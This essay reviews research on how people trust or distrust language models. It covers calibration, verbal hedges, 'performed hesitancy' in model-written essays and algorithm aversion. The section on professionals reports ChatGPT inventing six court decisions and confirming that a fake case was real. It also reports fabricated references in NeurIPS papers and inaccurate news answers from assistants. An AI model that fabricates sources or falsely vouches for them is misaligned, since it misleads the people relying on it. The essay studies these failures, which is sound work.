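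The score also measures misplaced trust per wrong answer, so it doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer mistakes. Someone using GPT-4 might trust each wrong answer slightly more and still get far fewer wrong answers than someone using Alpaca. The study explains well how a stronger model could mislead people more, but it provides only weak evidence that GPT-4 did so overall.

Vafa and colleagues compare this process with judging another person's expertise, but they didn't ask people to make predictions about a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) provides part of the missing comparison. Its participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. The paper also describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that questions hard for people would also be hard for a language model.

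### Newer tests of trust after mistakes

More recent experiments confirm that people generalise too broadly about AI, but the results don't always follow the expected pattern. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that when people's confidence in an AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with 3 to 4 points more confidence, even if the two tasks had nothing in common. The paper suggests that people form one overall impression of an AI instead of a separate one for each kind of task. Products such as ChatGPT may encourage this by offering many abilities through the same chat window.

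Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether mistakes on easy tasks damage trust more than mistakes on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram, so their bids reflected how likely they thought it was to succeed.

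The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who had seen errors on hard ones (25 cents). But in a questionnaire, people who had seen errors on easy diagrams lowered their general expectations of AI more.

This doesn't necessarily contradict Vafa's results. Before bidding, participants saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so they had less need to infer its ability from how difficult the diagrams were. They also judged pictures, where a missing arrow is visible, rather than explanations that might sound convincing.

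A 50-cent reward is worth 45 cents on average if the tool succeeds nine times out of ten, 35 cents if it succeeds seven times, and 25 cents if it succeeds five times. The average bid should then have fallen by 20 cents between the best and worst tool, but it fell by only 6. Bids were far below the apparent value of the most reliable tool but only slightly below that of the least reliable one. People may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted their own ability to write the instructions. But they seem to have adjusted too little in both directions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always trust AI too much.

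### What "likely" and "it's complicated" are worth

When models express uncertainty in words, readers need to understand those words as the model uses them. A 2026 study in *npj Complexity* compared the percentages that people and language models associate with words such as "maybe" and "almost certain". One of the researchers writes in *Stuff* that people and models agreed on extremes such as "impossible" but differed considerably on hedges such as "maybe". For example, he writes, a model might use "likely" for a probability of 80 per cent while a reader takes it to mean about 65 per cent.

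In that example, the reader would trust the answer too little, the opposite of what Steyvers and colleagues found. The error could be more dangerous with a word like "unlikely". If a model's "unlikely" means a 30 per cent chance of a side effect and a doctor takes it to mean 10 per cent, the doctor will underestimate the risk. The models' percentages also changed when the prompt said "she" instead of "he", or was in Chinese instead of English. Giving the percentage along with the word would avoid the misunderstanding, but the percentage would be useful only if the model were well calibrated.

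Other hedges don't correspond to any probability. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) distinguishes words that limit a claim or point to evidence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from what he calls performed hesitancy, such as remarks that an issue is complex. These remarks sound cautious but don't tell the reader what is uncertain or why. He compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

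The models' essays had 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, compared with 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts. That is about 12 markers in an average model essay and 5 in an average expert essay. The models also left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, compared with under 3 per cent for experts.

The models did, however, use the more informative kind of hedge 0.242 times per sentence, less often than the experts (0.283) but more often than the non-experts (0.182).

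Several features of the study make the result uncertain. A language model labelled the texts, and Bakhshi didn't systematically check its labels against human ones. The models were instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty, which he thinks reduced empty hedging but could just as well have encouraged it. The expert essays came largely from magazines such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, whose editors may have cut empty hedges. He also didn't check whether any of the claims were true, so the labels don't show whether the doubt was justified.

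A hedge helps readers only if the model uses it more often for doubtful claims. If a model calls every issue complex, readers can't use that phrase to tell which claims are doubtful, just as they can't use the model's fluency. Steyvers and colleagues found that a plain "I am not sure" lowers readers' trust. Bakhshi didn't test how readers respond to vaguer expressions.

### Mistakes that professionals missed

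Participants in an online experiment have little reason to check an answer carefully, but professionals who had reason to check have also missed invented material. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes.

Reviewers of scientific papers have missed similar mistakes. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, or about one per cent of the papers it had checked. GPTZero sells software for detecting such errors, so it had an interest in finding them. Reviewers rarely look up every reference, whoever wrote the paper.

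Invented references show why fluency misleads. Until recently, few people would have gone to the trouble of making up a reference with plausible authors, a plausible title and the right format, so a reference that looked real was good evidence that the source existed.

These cases show that such mistakes can get past trained readers, but not how often, because nobody counts the ones that lawyers and researchers catch before submitting their work.

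In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. The journalists were looking for mistakes, so the study doesn't measure how many mistakes ordinary readers would notice. The assistants have also changed since then.

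### When people trust AI too little

Anthis and colleagues cite research in which people abandoned simple algorithms after minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than a human adviser, a tendency called algorithm aversion. They also cite studies in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The preference depends partly on the task, such as whether people consider it objective or a matter of taste.

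A label can also reduce trust. In experiments that Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published in 2024, nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Because an AI label lowers trust in true and false statements alike, it may improve what Steyvers calls calibration by correcting general overconfidence, but it doesn't improve discrimination, the ability to tell which statements to believe.

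### Learning a model's limits and checking its claims

People easily use some machines that are very unlike humans. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't do anything else. People rely on it because they know what it can do. The researchers suggest that trust depends on how clearly users understand what a tool does well, and that users can learn this through experience even if the tool's strengths and weaknesses are nothing like a person's. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, and a language model's limits are harder to learn than a calculator's because they vary with the wording of a request and change with each new version.

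Experience helps users judge a model's reliability only if they find out which answers were wrong. A programmer usually finds out when the code fails to run. Someone who asks about history or law may never discover the mistake, and each wrong answer they accept makes the model seem more reliable.

Encouraging people to think more carefully can help. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* cites an experiment in which making people reason deliberately about an AI system helped them understand more accurately what knowledge it used. But deliberate reasoning takes time and can't replace missing knowledge, as the participants who tried to correct the models' multiple-choice answers found.

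Checking claims against a source outside the model is more dependable. Taillandier and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for research they might have missed, and it suggested 64 publications. They checked each one against publishers' records and excluded any they couldn't verify. They then screened the rest by the same criteria as publications from an ordinary database search, and only six made it into their review.
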